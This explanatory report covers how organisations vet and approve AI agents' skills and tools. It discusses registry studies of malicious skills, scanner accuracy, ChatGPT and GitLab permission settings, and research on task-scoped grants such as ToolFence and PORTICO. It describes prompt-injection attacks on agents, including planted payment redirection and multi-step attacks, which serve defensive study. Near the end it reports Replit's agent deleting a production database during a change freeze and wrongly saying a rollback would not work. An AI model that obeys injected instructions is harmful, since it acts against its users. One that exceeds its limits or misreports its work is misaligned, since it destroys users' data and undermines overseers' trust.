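Liu, Wang and colleagues used an automated scan with a broad definition of flaws, which included both malicious code and careless practices such as failing to specify an exact version of an outside software library. On the 200 skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the flawed skills. After allowing for these errors and for variation between runs, they estimated that 23–30% of skills were flawed.

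Working for Snyk, a company that sells security scanning, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) scanned skills and checked some of the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed 76 as malicious, but the real number may be higher because they didn't have time to check every flagged skill.

Liu, Chen and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolation, with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined each one and confirmed 157 as malicious.

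*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review, which relies on a language model. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the foundation behind ClawHub, cautions that these verdicts are not confirmed facts. A verdict of "suspicious" means only that someone should review the skill before trusting it.

| Study | Skills examined | Flawed or suspicious | Malicious | Method |
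|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 (December 2025) | 26.1% had a flaw; 5.2% had a severe one | No separate count | Automated scan |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 (February 2026) | 36.8% had an issue; 13.4% had a critical one | 76 (1.9%) | Automated scan, then a partial check by hand |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 (January 2026) | 4.4% matched a suspicious pattern | 157 (0.16%) | Pattern search, test run and two reviewers |
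| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 (May 2026) | 37.8% suspicious | 206 (0.3%) | Automated verdict |

These categories are easy to confuse. Jiang and colleagues at one point call Snyk's 36.8% a "malicious-skill rate", although it is about 19 times the share Snyk confirmed as malicious.

Even the confirmed rates are uncertain. The 0.16% figure could be too low because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers found untriggered code or instructions in 93.2% of a sample of flagged skills that had passed the test. The figure could also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 skills again and judged only 95 clearly malicious, which would lower the rate to about 0.1%.

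A randomly chosen public skill is therefore unlikely to be malware, but it may well have a weakness an attacker could exploit. But people don't install skills at random. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh, so someone who sticks to well-known skills probably faces less risk. None of these studies measured how often people install malicious skills.

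A registry's own checks don't remove the need for a review. *MalSkills* (2026), which tests a new detection method, reports that two of its authors confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand across seven registries. Three registries that already claimed to run security checks contained 262 of those skills.

### What scanning adds

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The most accurate overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Among scanners that registries use, the best missed 4.9% but wrongly flagged 17.8%. With its best-performing model, skill-vetter took about 78 seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent per skill.

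Because malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 160 of a registry's 100,000 skills are malicious, matching the 0.16% rate. At skill-vetter's error rates, a scan would catch about 149 of them and wrongly flag about 6,290 harmless skills, so only one flagged skill in 43 would be malicious. The scan would still be useful, because a skill that passed would have roughly a one in 8,000 chance of being malicious, down from one in 625 before the scan. These numbers may be optimistic, because researchers had made most of the malicious test skills, and scanners generally did worse on skills from real registries.

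A person can often clear a false alarm quickly. For example, one skill that makes phone calls was blocked because it sent its access key to the company that issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. Over a third of the false findings that Yang and colleagues analysed involved access to passwords, keys or local settings. In these cases the reviewer has to decide whether the access serves the skill's purpose, and someone who knows why they want the skill is well placed to judge that.

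Using several scanners covers more kinds of risk but produces conflicting verdicts. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub and found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive access and undisclosed behaviour in the skill's instructions. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%, so a clean result from SkillSpector alone would offer little protection against malware.

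*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for sending voice messages that one scanner blocked and three passed. The verdicts differed over a command that included an access token, which works like a password. If an approval screen showed only the four verdicts, the user would have to guess which scanner was right. If it also showed the command, the user could at least ask the skill's author for a safer way to pass the token.

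People will probably learn to ignore the warnings that Saha and Hemanth prefer if almost half of all skills carry one. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. ClawHub's own fixed rules caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills in the test, but they never blocked a harmless one. A registry could therefore block whatever such narrow rules match and use warnings for the rest, with little risk of driving users to workarounds.

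Scanners can also help select which skills a person should read. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores a skill's text before anyone uses it and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer, though it misses harmful behaviour that appears only in the accompanying code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want registries to hold back every skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. Their scan found 534 such skills, which would take about 130 to 270 hours to review at 15 to 30 minutes each. The work grows with the registry. skills.sh listed over 1.3 million skills by October 2026, and reviewing only 1% of them at the same pace would take at least 3,250 hours.

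Individual users have far less to check. Scanning the three skills in Skilldex's example would take about four minutes, and the user could then read the flagged lines first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise users to check a skill's source and read its scripts even when a scan finds nothing, and to be wary of any skill that asks for elevated privileges or downloads other programs.

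## How do organisations approve tools, and what happens when a tool changes?

A company can leave each employee to review the tools and skills they use, or have an administrator decide for everyone. ChatGPT and GitLab both offer the second option. Having an administrator decide spares hundreds of people from reading the same skill, but one careless approval affects all of them. The administrator also has to revisit decisions, because suppliers keep changing tools after a company has approved them.

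### Who, what and when in ChatGPT

In the versions of ChatGPT for organisations, an app connects ChatGPT to an outside service such as Google Drive or Slack. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three separate settings. Role access controls who can use an app, actions control what the app can do, and permissions control when ChatGPT asks before using it.

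Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has grown into a retailer with 300 staff, and it connects its order system to ChatGPT. The administrator could give access only to customer service, enable the actions that find and edit orders, leave the delete action off, and require approval for edits. If an employee then asks ChatGPT to delete an order, ChatGPT has no delete action to propose, so nobody has to refuse it. The role and action settings grant capabilities, while permissions, such as the approval requirement for edits, govern their use.

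The strictest permission setting makes ChatGPT ask even before it reads anything. The next lets it read freely but makes it ask before changing anything, and a looser one approves low-risk actions automatically. Administrators can let ChatGPT act without ever asking only in individual apps that support this, because the workspace-wide default doesn't include that option. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, employees in a managed workspace can't save "always allow" as a lasting permission for app actions, which removes one way for individual users to widen an agent's access.

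Which apps are on by default depends on the company's plan. New Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and apps added later are generally off until an administrator enables them. On the Business plan, apps are on by default, so a small company could have dozens of connections available that nobody there has considered.

The controls are weaker for skills. ChatGPT distributes apps and skills in packages called plugins, and when an administrator disables an app, any skills in the plugin that don't need it may remain available. If a plugin contains only skills, the administrator can choose which roles receive it automatically, but other eligible members can still use it even if their role shows "Disabled". OpenAI points out that a skill supplies only instructions, and that reading a file in Google Drive still requires a connected app. That limits the damage, but a skill containing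 managers' instructions for approving large refunds could still reach staff it wasn't meant for.

### Admission and tool rules in GitLab

GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, divides the decision differently, with someone first admitting an agent to a project. Before that, administrators can ban custom agents or those from outside the organisation, according to GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping*. Until version 19.1, released in June 2026, an admitted agent could use any of its tools, including destructive ones, without further review.

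GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the rules that version added, under which an administrator sets each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". Before using a tool set to ask, the agent pauses and shows the user a card with the tool's name and a description of the action. GitLab hides a tool set to deny from the agent, so no user can approve a call by mistake.

The owner of a top-level group sets rules for all its projects, and a project's maintainers can make them stricter but not looser. If the group requires approval before an agent deletes a file, a project can ban deletion but can't allow it without approval. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

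GitLab's documentation is unclear about what happens to a tool with no rule. Its table of defaults allows reading and requires approval for writing and deleting, but the same page says that a tool without a rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator would be wise to set a rule for every delete tool rather than rely on the default.

The rules also don't yet apply everywhere. The feature is in beta, and one known issue GitLab lists is that the rules have no effect on agents running in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. Enforcement for sessions on a developer's own computer is off by default while GitLab enables it group by group, according to GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`*, an engineering record of the rollout. An administrator could set a tool to "Always Deny" and agents could still use it where the rule isn't enforced.

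### Rules on loading skills and plugins

Some agents load a skill by calling a tool, so software can check the call. Google Cloud lets administrators write rules for these checks in ordinary language. Its example rule forbids loading any skill that can send messages if the conversation already contains content from web pages, inbound email or uploaded documents. When the agent tries to load its email skill after reading a web page, the software blocks the call, and the agent cannot use that skill's tools for the rest of the session.

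The rule depends on the order of events, though. If the agent loads the email skill before it reads the web page, it has already passed the check on loading, so the administrator would need another rule on sending the email itself. Google's software can apply that kind of rule too. In another of Google's examples, the software inspects a request to install code packages and blocks the request if any package is not on an approved list.

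In Anthropic's Claude Code, an administrator can restrict which marketplaces staff may add plugins from. This is much less work than judging every plugin, but it means trusting whoever runs the marketplace to judge them, and unsafe skills have passed the checks of several public registries.

### Frozen copies and automatic updates

A company can connect ChatGPT to an MCP server of its choosing. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT works from a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. If the developer changes the server, the snapshot stays the same until an administrator refreshes it and publishes the update. On the Enterprise plan, new actions are switched off at first, and changes to existing actions appear as a diff, which marks what changed so that the reviewer doesn't have to read the rest again.

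OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when an app needs review, which is a weakness in this process. If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and the employee gets an error that doesn't suggest contacting anyone. An administrator may first hear about the change from a colleague whose work has stopped, which makes it harder to take the time to review the diff carefully.

OpenAI treats updates more leniently in its public plugin directory. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer whose plugin uses an MCP server must submit five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should not act, and a video demonstration. A review team then assesses the plugin. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If a check flags a change, a new tool stays unavailable and an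 existing tool keeps its previously approved description.

Changes to a plugin's skills require a new package, which must go through checks and review. A developer who rewrites a paragraph in a skill may therefore face more scrutiny than one who adds a tool to the server. A practical reason is that OpenAI receives the skill's files and can keep the approved copy, whereas the tool runs on the developer's server. The developer can see which metadata the automated check evaluated, such as a tool's description, but a description doesn't prove what the tool's code does.

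For many apps, though not all, ChatGPT lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all actions the supplier adds later, only the read-only ones, or none. This choice doesn't affect actions that are already enabled.

GitLab freezes agents as well as tools. When a company enables an agent from the catalogue described in GitLab's *AI Catalog*, GitLab pins it to a version that nobody can alter. If the agent's maker rewrites its standing instructions, GitLab creates a new version and the company's projects stay on the old one. The exception is the project that manages the agent, which always runs the latest version. GitLab's own foundational agents have no versions to pin.

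### A read-only tool that learns to delete

Suppose the retailer approved its order app when the app could only find orders. The administrator let ChatGPT read orders without asking but required it to get approval before making changes. Six months later, the supplier gives the app a new action that deletes orders.

| Arrangement | What happens to the delete action |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, enable all new actions | It becomes available, and ChatGPT asks an employee before each deletion |
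| ChatGPT, enable only new read actions | It stays off, provided ChatGPT classes it as a write action |
| ChatGPT, disable new actions | It stays off until an administrator enables it |
| Custom MCP server with a frozen snapshot | It doesn't appear until an administrator refreshes the list, and then it is off |
| GitLab, with no rule for the new tool | The agent asks first under the table of defaults, but deletes without asking under the page's other statement |

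If the retailer enables all new actions, nobody there decides whether the agent should be able to delete orders. Employees are only asked to approve or reject each deletion. If the administrator has also allowed this app to act without asking, the agent could delete an order before anyone at the company knows the action exists.

Enabling only new read actions stops the deletion, but it would also allow a new action that exports every customer's name and address, since exporting is a form of reading. For an agent that handles outside email, more access to private data can be as dangerous as the ability to delete it. Disabling all new actions avoids this, but harmless improvements then have to wait for a review. I expect that delay to be a minor problem for an app that adds a few actions a year and a considerable one for an app that adds them weekly.

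OpenAI moved the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the existing Google Drive app, so an app that companies had already approved could do more. OpenAI left the combined actions off for Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enables them, but turned them on by default for Business workspaces.

Suppose instead that the supplier adds no action but changes the code on its server so that each "find order" search also deletes orders more than two years old. The tool's name and inputs stay the same. The snapshot still matches the server's description, ChatGPT's settings have no new action to catch, and every arrangement in the table would let the deletion happen.

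Access rights in the underlying system might still prevent the deletion. If the server connects to the order database through a read-only account, the database rejects the deletion regardless of the tool's code. This works only if someone other than the supplier controls the database. ChatGPT keeps these access rights separate from its own settings, so a company can limit both.

Companies can also waive this protection in advance. For Microsoft apps such as Outlook, the permissions that an administrator reviews can include some for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT can't yet perform. Granting them early avoids another round of approval, but the Microsoft permission is then already in place when the action becomes available, so OpenAI's action settings are the only remaining check on whether the agent gets it.

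### When permission to hold becomes permission to use

A single line in a skill can combine the decision to install it with the decision to let the agent use certain tools unprompted. In Claude Code, a skill's header can include a field called `allowed-tools`, and Claude may use the tools listed there without asking while the skill is active. Someone who installs a skill for tidying up a project might therefore, perhaps unknowingly, let the agent run shell commands without asking them. An approval screen like Skilldex's would not show this permission.

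OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that employees build for repeated work and share with colleagues. These agents ask for approval before every write action by default, but for some apps the builder can choose "Never ask" for everyone who runs the agent. The administrator's permission settings for ordinary conversations don't carry over to these agents, although broader workspace policies still apply.

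The builder can also connect the agent through a shared account, which lets colleagues use access they don't have themselves. An agent that works in Slack has to use shared connections, and the builder can set it to respond to every message in a channel. If the builder has also chosen "Never ask", a colleague's message could cause the agent to send an email from the builder's account without anyone approving it. OpenAI warns about this risk and recommends using a service account, which doesn't belong to any individual, and giving it only the access the agent needs.

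Builders can keep some control without bringing back the prompts. They can describe a limit in ordinary language, such as sending email only to company addresses, and check the rule that ChatGPT generates from it. These rules restrict what the agent asks an app to do but don't filter what the app returns. For example, even if a builder stops the agent from searching for "confidential", a permitted search could still return an email containing that word.

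Saved approvals can also override an administrator's settings by accident. GitLab's rollout record describes a fault that could let a tool run automatically because of an approval stored with the agent's workflow, even though the administrator had set the tool to require approval. GitLab's engineers required a fix before the full rollout and had completed part of it.

GitLab's rule for projects suggests a way to prevent such conflicts. If allow, ask and deny count as 0, 1 and 2, the setting that applies should be the highest one that anybody with authority has chosen:

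applied setting = max(administrator's setting, skill's or builder's setting)

If the administrator chose to ask (1) and a skill requests free use (0), the agent asks. A skill could then make the rules stricter but never looser. The company would lose some of the convenience of pre-approval, such as being able to run a well-tested skill overnight. An administrator who wants that convenience could lower the company's setting for that tool, which would at least be a deliberate decision.

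### How common up-front limits are

Of the 21 systems Wang and colleagues studied, 16 had scope settings, 15 had approval of individual actions, and 14 had written policies. At least three systems had all three features, because the counts add up to 45, and the total could not exceed 42 if every system had at most two.

Scope settings also include limits on code repositories, login credentials and the machine an agent runs on, so they don't always involve a list of approved tools. The count of 14 policies also includes five that are only written instructions the model is expected to obey.

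Default permissions seem to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues traced every public incident in their collection to systems that allowed everything until a user restricted them. They don't report how many incidents they collected or how widely people used such systems, so their finding can't be used to estimate how much safer a restrictive default is.

Access that widens with each saved approval is also hard to track, because few if any of the surveyed systems showed users how far it had widened. After several months, an administrator would struggle to tell which of the original limits still applied. The survey relies on public documents up to April 2026, so it may miss features that companies keep private, and it predates GitLab's tool rules.

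### Binding rules and advice

Governments and standards bodies have mostly issued voluntary guidance on this subject, including the joint guidance on agents that CISA announced in 2026 and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the same year. Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, which is close to the argument for pre-task review.

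Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not the retailer's complaints agent. Article 14 doesn't require a company to approve an agent's tools one by one. A company could use such approvals as part of its evidence of oversight, but it would also need people who can intervene once the system is running.

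The most detailed advice on the approval itself comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an organisation has authorised an agent to do in one particular workflow. The same agent needs a separate profile for each workflow. The record has seven sections:

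- the agent's identity, purpose and limits
- the workflow, systems and data around it
- its authority, including which events need a checkpoint
- the technical controls that enforce those limits
- the evidence required for release and for any wider authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- sign-offs and the conditions for authorising the agent again

The retailer might record that the complaints agent may look up orders, needs a named approver for refunds above $50, and must not delete orders. The playbook requires a technical control to enforce every limit, so the retailer would also have to withhold the delete action from the agent. The person responsible for the deployment and the person accountable for its risks both sign before the agent goes live.

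A new tool requires another authorisation. If the retailer later wanted the agent to delete duplicate orders, it would have to update the profile, test the agent again and collect new signatures. The profile also lists each MCP connection, with its scope and the conditions for withdrawing it.

The playbook says that when one agent calls another, the called agent may do only what both agents have permission to do. If the complaints agent has no access to the courier, it can't call the shipping agent to redirect a parcel. But the rule as written covers only calls, so it wouldn't stop the complaints agent from misleading the shipping agent through a note on an order, as in the earlier example.

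The World Economic Forum based the playbook on workshops, interviews and meetings with practitioners. The playbook doesn't compare companies that use the profile with companies that don't, so the profile's benefits are plausible but unmeasured. The paperwork could be heavy for a low-risk agent, although organisations may adjust the detail to the risk.

A larger problem is that a written profile doesn't detect a supplier's update. The playbook calls for profiles to eventually become machine-readable, so that software can compare versions and enforce the limits while the agent runs. Until then, the retailer could have a signed profile that prohibits deletion while its ChatGPT workspace enables every new action the supplier adds.

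## What happens when the agent needs something that was not approved?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why some invoices show the wrong total. The developer has allowed the agent to read and edit the project's code and run its tests. The code looks correct and the tests pass, so the agent suspects bad data in the orders table of the company's database, which it has no permission to open. Even a careful review beforehand leaves gaps like this one, because nobody can foresee everything a task will need.

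The developer can stop the agent there, approve a single query, grant access for the rest of the task, or give the agent database access permanently.

### Four answers to one request

If the developer says no, the agent reports what it is missing, and the developer either looks at the table personally or leaves the bug alone. Refusing is the safest choice for the data, but it leaves the task unfinished. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that refusing stays safe however capable the agent is.

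Approving one query lets the developer judge exactly what will run, such as a request for twenty orders from last Tuesday. The agent has no access afterwards. But finding the bug may take thirty queries, and the developer has to decide on each one.

The software also has to ensure that one approval allows only one action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of permission to buy a single item. If a call times out and the agent tries again, or if two agents share the permission, checking each attempt separately could let two purchases through. To prevent this, one agent reserves the purchase before making it, so the other can't use the same permission. Unlike a read query, a query that adds $50 to a customer's account does harm if it runs twice.

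A grant for the task could let the agent read the orders table until it has fixed the bug. One decision then covers all thirty queries, including those the developer never sees.

Permanent access saves the most effort, but the agent will still be able to read customers' orders next week, when the developer asks it to correct a spelling mistake on the home page. Anyone who hijacks the agent with a prompt injection will be able to read them too.

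| Answer | What the developer judges | What the agent still has next week | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whether to do the work by hand | Nothing new | An unfinished task |
| Approve one query | The exact query | Nothing new | A new request for every query |
| Grant for the task | A kind of query and its limits | Nothing new, if the grant really ends | Queries that nobody has read |
| Widen permanently | All future uses, mostly unknown | Database access | Risk in unrelated tasks |

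A task grant usually suits this kind of work best, provided it is narrow and really ends.

### How ToolFence adds a permission

*ToolFence* sets out a full procedure for granting a missing capability:

1. Before the task, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so text planted in a web page or a tool's description can't influence it.
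2. During the task, a fixed program checks every call against the list. If a call needs a permission that isn't there, the program denies it and records it as a proposal, with its exact inputs and the current stage of the task. The proposal gives the agent no access.
3. A reviewer approves or refuses the proposal. The reviewer is either the trusted host (the application that runs the agent) or a separate model isolated from the agent's conversation.
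4. If the reviewer approves, the program adds a permission that applies only to this task and allows a set number of uses.
5. The agent has to make the call again, and the program checks it like any other.

Each permission specifies a tool, its effect and the number of uses. It also specifies where each sensitive input must come from, such as the user's request or a specific field in another tool's output. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay but a planted message leads it to pay "Mallory" instead, the program blocks the payment because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and amount do.

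*ToolFence* writes the permissions and progress at any moment as μ = (s, Γ, D). Here s is the stage of the task, Γ is the collection of permissions with their remaining uses, and D is the data that tools have returned. A separate set, R, contains the rules for when each call may run. Approving a proposal adds one rule, ρ, and one permission, γ:

R → R ∪ {ρ}

(s, Γ, D) → (s, Γ ⊎ {γ}, D)

The symbol ⊎ adds an item even if an identical one is already there, so two single-use permissions allow two uses. Approving the grant doesn't run the query, so the stage and the data stay the same. When a tool returns data, only D grows, so the text "the user has approved this" in a file can't create a permission.

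The fresh check matters because the task may have moved to another stage since the request, or another agent may have used up the permission. The program reserves one use of the permission before the call runs. It counts that use as taken if the call succeeds and restores it if the call is confirmed to have failed. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't reuse it after a timeout and make the same payment twice.

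*ToolFence* saves the general form of each approved permission, without its values, and reuses it in later sessions. Once it has approved a transfer whose recipient and amount came from the user's request, a later transfer of the same form needs no new review. In one test, this cut reviews from 1.8 to 0.9 per task without letting more attacks through. Each saved form is still a standing rule, so a person acting as reviewer should know that approving one request may also allow later ones.

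### Why a grant needs a stricter review than a call

A developer who approves one query has read it, but a grant covers queries that the agent hasn't written yet and may write after reading something malicious. A mistaken grant may leak the whole table, compared with twenty orders for a mistaken approval of the single query.

*ToolFence* includes an experiment on how much the limits in a grant matter. The researchers collected 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposals and counted how many the software accepted as they added limits one by one:

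| What the grant restricts | Unauthorised proposals accepted, banking tasks | Unauthorised proposals accepted, memory-poisoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also the source of its inputs | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

The software accepted every legitimate proposal throughout. The exact percentages mean little, because the researchers added proposals made at the wrong stage or after the permitted uses had run out, which the last two limits are designed to catch. But the experiment shows that a grant restricts little if it names only a tool, as "database access" does. A better grant would allow up to fifty read-only queries on the orders table while the agent investigates the invoice bug.

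Five unauthorised proposals passed every limit. All came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, a rule about sources couldn't catch it.

A limit set in advance can also reduce the harm from a bad approval. In *Agent libOS* (2026), whoever runs the agent can limit what it may access during a task. The agent's later requests must fall within that limit as well as get a person's approval, so approval alone can't grant access. If the limit excludes customers' passwords, a tired developer who clicks "yes" still can't release them. The drawback is that when the agent legitimately needs something outside the limit, work stops until someone sets up the task again.

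### What the ToolFence tests found

*ToolFence* reports tests on four sets of attacks and four models. On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, the share of successful attacks on an agent running Qwen3-max fell from 21.2% to zero. When it was not under attack, the agent completed 64.3% of its tasks with the defence and 66.3% without it.

The value of mid-task grants shows up in a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B:

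| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 |
| A model reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |
| *ToolFence* without mid-task grants | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Full *ToolFence* | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |

Refusing every unforeseen request lowered the task completion rate by 8.5 percentage points and prevented almost no additional attacks. Reviewing every call required three times as many reviews as the full system, completed slightly fewer tasks, and stopped slightly fewer attacks.

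The defence was much weaker against attacks that unfold over many steps. On AgentLAB, which tests such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary for the work, and the reviewer may then approve too broad a permission. In the invoice example, the attacker might write in both a bug report and a log entry that the totals depend on customers' stored card details.

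A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, did all the reviewing in these tests, so the results support the design of the grants but provide no evidence on how well a person would judge the same proposals.

### How a grant ends

The simplest way to limit a permission is to have it expire after a set time, such as one hour. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a permission can remain valid after the task is complete or run out halfway through it.

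*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a way to end an agent's temporary access once the reason for granting it has gone. "Lingering authority" is access that remains after that point. In the main example, a coding agent changes one file and finds that it has to change a second. Software called PORTICO grants access to the second file and withdraws it when the relevant test passes. PORTICO runs the test itself, and the agent cannot end or extend the grant by announcing that it has finished.

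Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. In one test, both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse its earlier access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. The test only covered attempted reuse, so it confirms that withdrawal works but doesn't measure how often agents would misuse leftover access.

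Ending grants can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 97% with a fixed, broader list of permissions and 87% with PORTICO. They completed 21% with PORTICO's narrow starting permissions and no grants. In another 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with grant withdrawal and all 42 without it. Some grants ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. A workable system therefore needs an easy way to renew access.

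*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses leases for agents that run engineering software. A lease gives one agent permission for one action on one object, for a set task and time. An agent that designs a part can't pass its lease to the agent that simulates the part, which has to get its own. Renewing a lease requires a new check of the agent's authority and the versions it is working on, even if a simulation is still running.

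They also cover jobs that are still running when their lease ends. Stopping a long simulation could destroy useful work, so the job may finish, but the software holds back the result until it passes a check against the current design. If the job is dangerous or unauthorised, the software has to stop it or hand over control. The same approach would work for a slow database report, which could finish after the grant expires but stay hidden from the agent until someone renewed the access.

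A change in the agent can also end a grant. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), each grant specifies which changes to the agent leave it in force. Any other change, such as a switch to a different model, suspends the grant even if the agent's next action is minor.

Withdrawing access can't undo what the agent has already done, and any instructions it has read remain in its conversation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that cancelling a credential may not stop work the agent started with it. Before losing access, the agent might have scheduled a nightly query or passed part of the job to another agent. Whoever withdraws access has to find and stop that work too.

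An agent may also act after its permission has been withdrawn. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes testing for this by withdrawing permission while an email is waiting to go out. The software passes only if it sends nothing after the withdrawal.

### Accounts and credentials that the agent acquires

Some actions give the agent new access. Suppose the developer lets the agent create a temporary copy of the database with a cloud provider so it can experiment safely. The provider sends back a password. The developer approved the copy, but the password might also open the original.

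Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to acquire something doesn't settle whether the agent may use it. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and receipt are correct, but the machine arrives with administrator rights and access to outside networks. Checking the purchase records wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would look the same for a machine with the right access.

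Their design splits the process into six steps:

propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The software first authorises the purchase, sets aside the money and sends the order. It quarantines whatever comes back so that the agent can't use it, and works out from the provider's records what the new resource can do. It then decides whether to activate the resource, taking into account everything else the agent has. After activation, the agent gets a reference to the resource but never the password, and the software checks every use.

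A spending limit cannot replace this decision. An agent allowed one extra machine could open four free accounts under different names. It could also get a refund for a purchase but keep using the credential that came with it. Zhu and Wang's software therefore counts the resources an agent controls, regardless of their price or the names it used to get them.

In tests, the software accepted all 20 permitted sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang had defined these sequences in advance, so the result shows that the software follows its own rules in those cases. The design also relies on providers to report accurately what access a resource carries, and on every new resource passing through the quarantine. If an ordinary tool prints the password in its reply, the password reaches the agent without passing through the quarantine.

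Some cloud services already offer part of this protection. Amazon's, for instance, separates permission to start a machine from permission to give it a particular set of access rights. The developer could let the agent start machines but not choose their access rights.

### Letting a model hand out the tools

A model can decide to add a tool without involving a person. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on collections of tools that keep changing, as they might in a large company whose departments update their software independently. It also introduces STEWARD, a manager model that chooses tools and written guidance for each task, then adds more from a catalogue if the agent turns out to need them. In the invoice example, STEWARD could find a database tool and give it to the agent within seconds, with no step for human approval.

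Adding tools during the task helps agents finish it. In one comparison, it raised the success rate by 8.65 percentage points over using only the tools selected at the start. Success rates were still modest. The STEWARD method averaged 39.0% across six versions of the tool collection, and the best rival method averaged 36.4%.

Agents that search for their own tools tend to collect too many. The most successful agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, found about 90% of the tools on the most efficient route through a task, but only about 20% of the tools it collected were on that route. Qiao and colleagues found that STEWARD selected tools more accurately than rival methods. They treat surplus tools mainly as a selection problem, but under least privilege, each surplus tool is also access the task may not need.

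Their measure of success can't show whether automatic provisioning is safe. An agent succeeds if it makes all the required changes to the stored data:

required changes ⊆ changes the agent made

The agent may make other changes as well. One that corrected the invoice and also deleted an unrelated order would pass.

A manager model is good at finding which tool would help with a task, but whether the task justifies opening customer records may depend on things the model has never seen, such as a promise to a customer. A company could have a person approve a catalogue of low-risk tools and let the manager choose freely from it. Requests to read private data, change live records or send information outside the company would still go to a person. The person approving the catalogue would have to judge it as a whole, as well as each tool in it.

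### Access that only widens

Permanent grants accumulate. If A₀ is the access an agent starts with and g₁ to gₙ are the permissions its user has saved, its access after n approvals is

Aₙ = A₀ ∪ g₁ ∪ g₂ ∪ … ∪ gₙ

This formula never removes access. If the developer clicks "always allow" for database queries in March, web pages in April and email in May, the agent can then read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out. Willison warns against this combination, and the developer never decided to allow all three together.

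*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking people to renew their approvals too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" choices, while asking too rarely leaves outdated access in place. Products could make "allow for this task" the easiest button to click, so that a hurried user grants access that expires automatically.

Small temporary grants can also add up. *Access Control for Agentic AI* proposes a test in which an agent receives small grants over many tasks. The software passes if it refuses the eleventh task, keeping the total within a fixed limit.

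Wang and colleagues cite the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025 as a consequence of access widening with each saved approval. Published accounts support only part of this claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent, and held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

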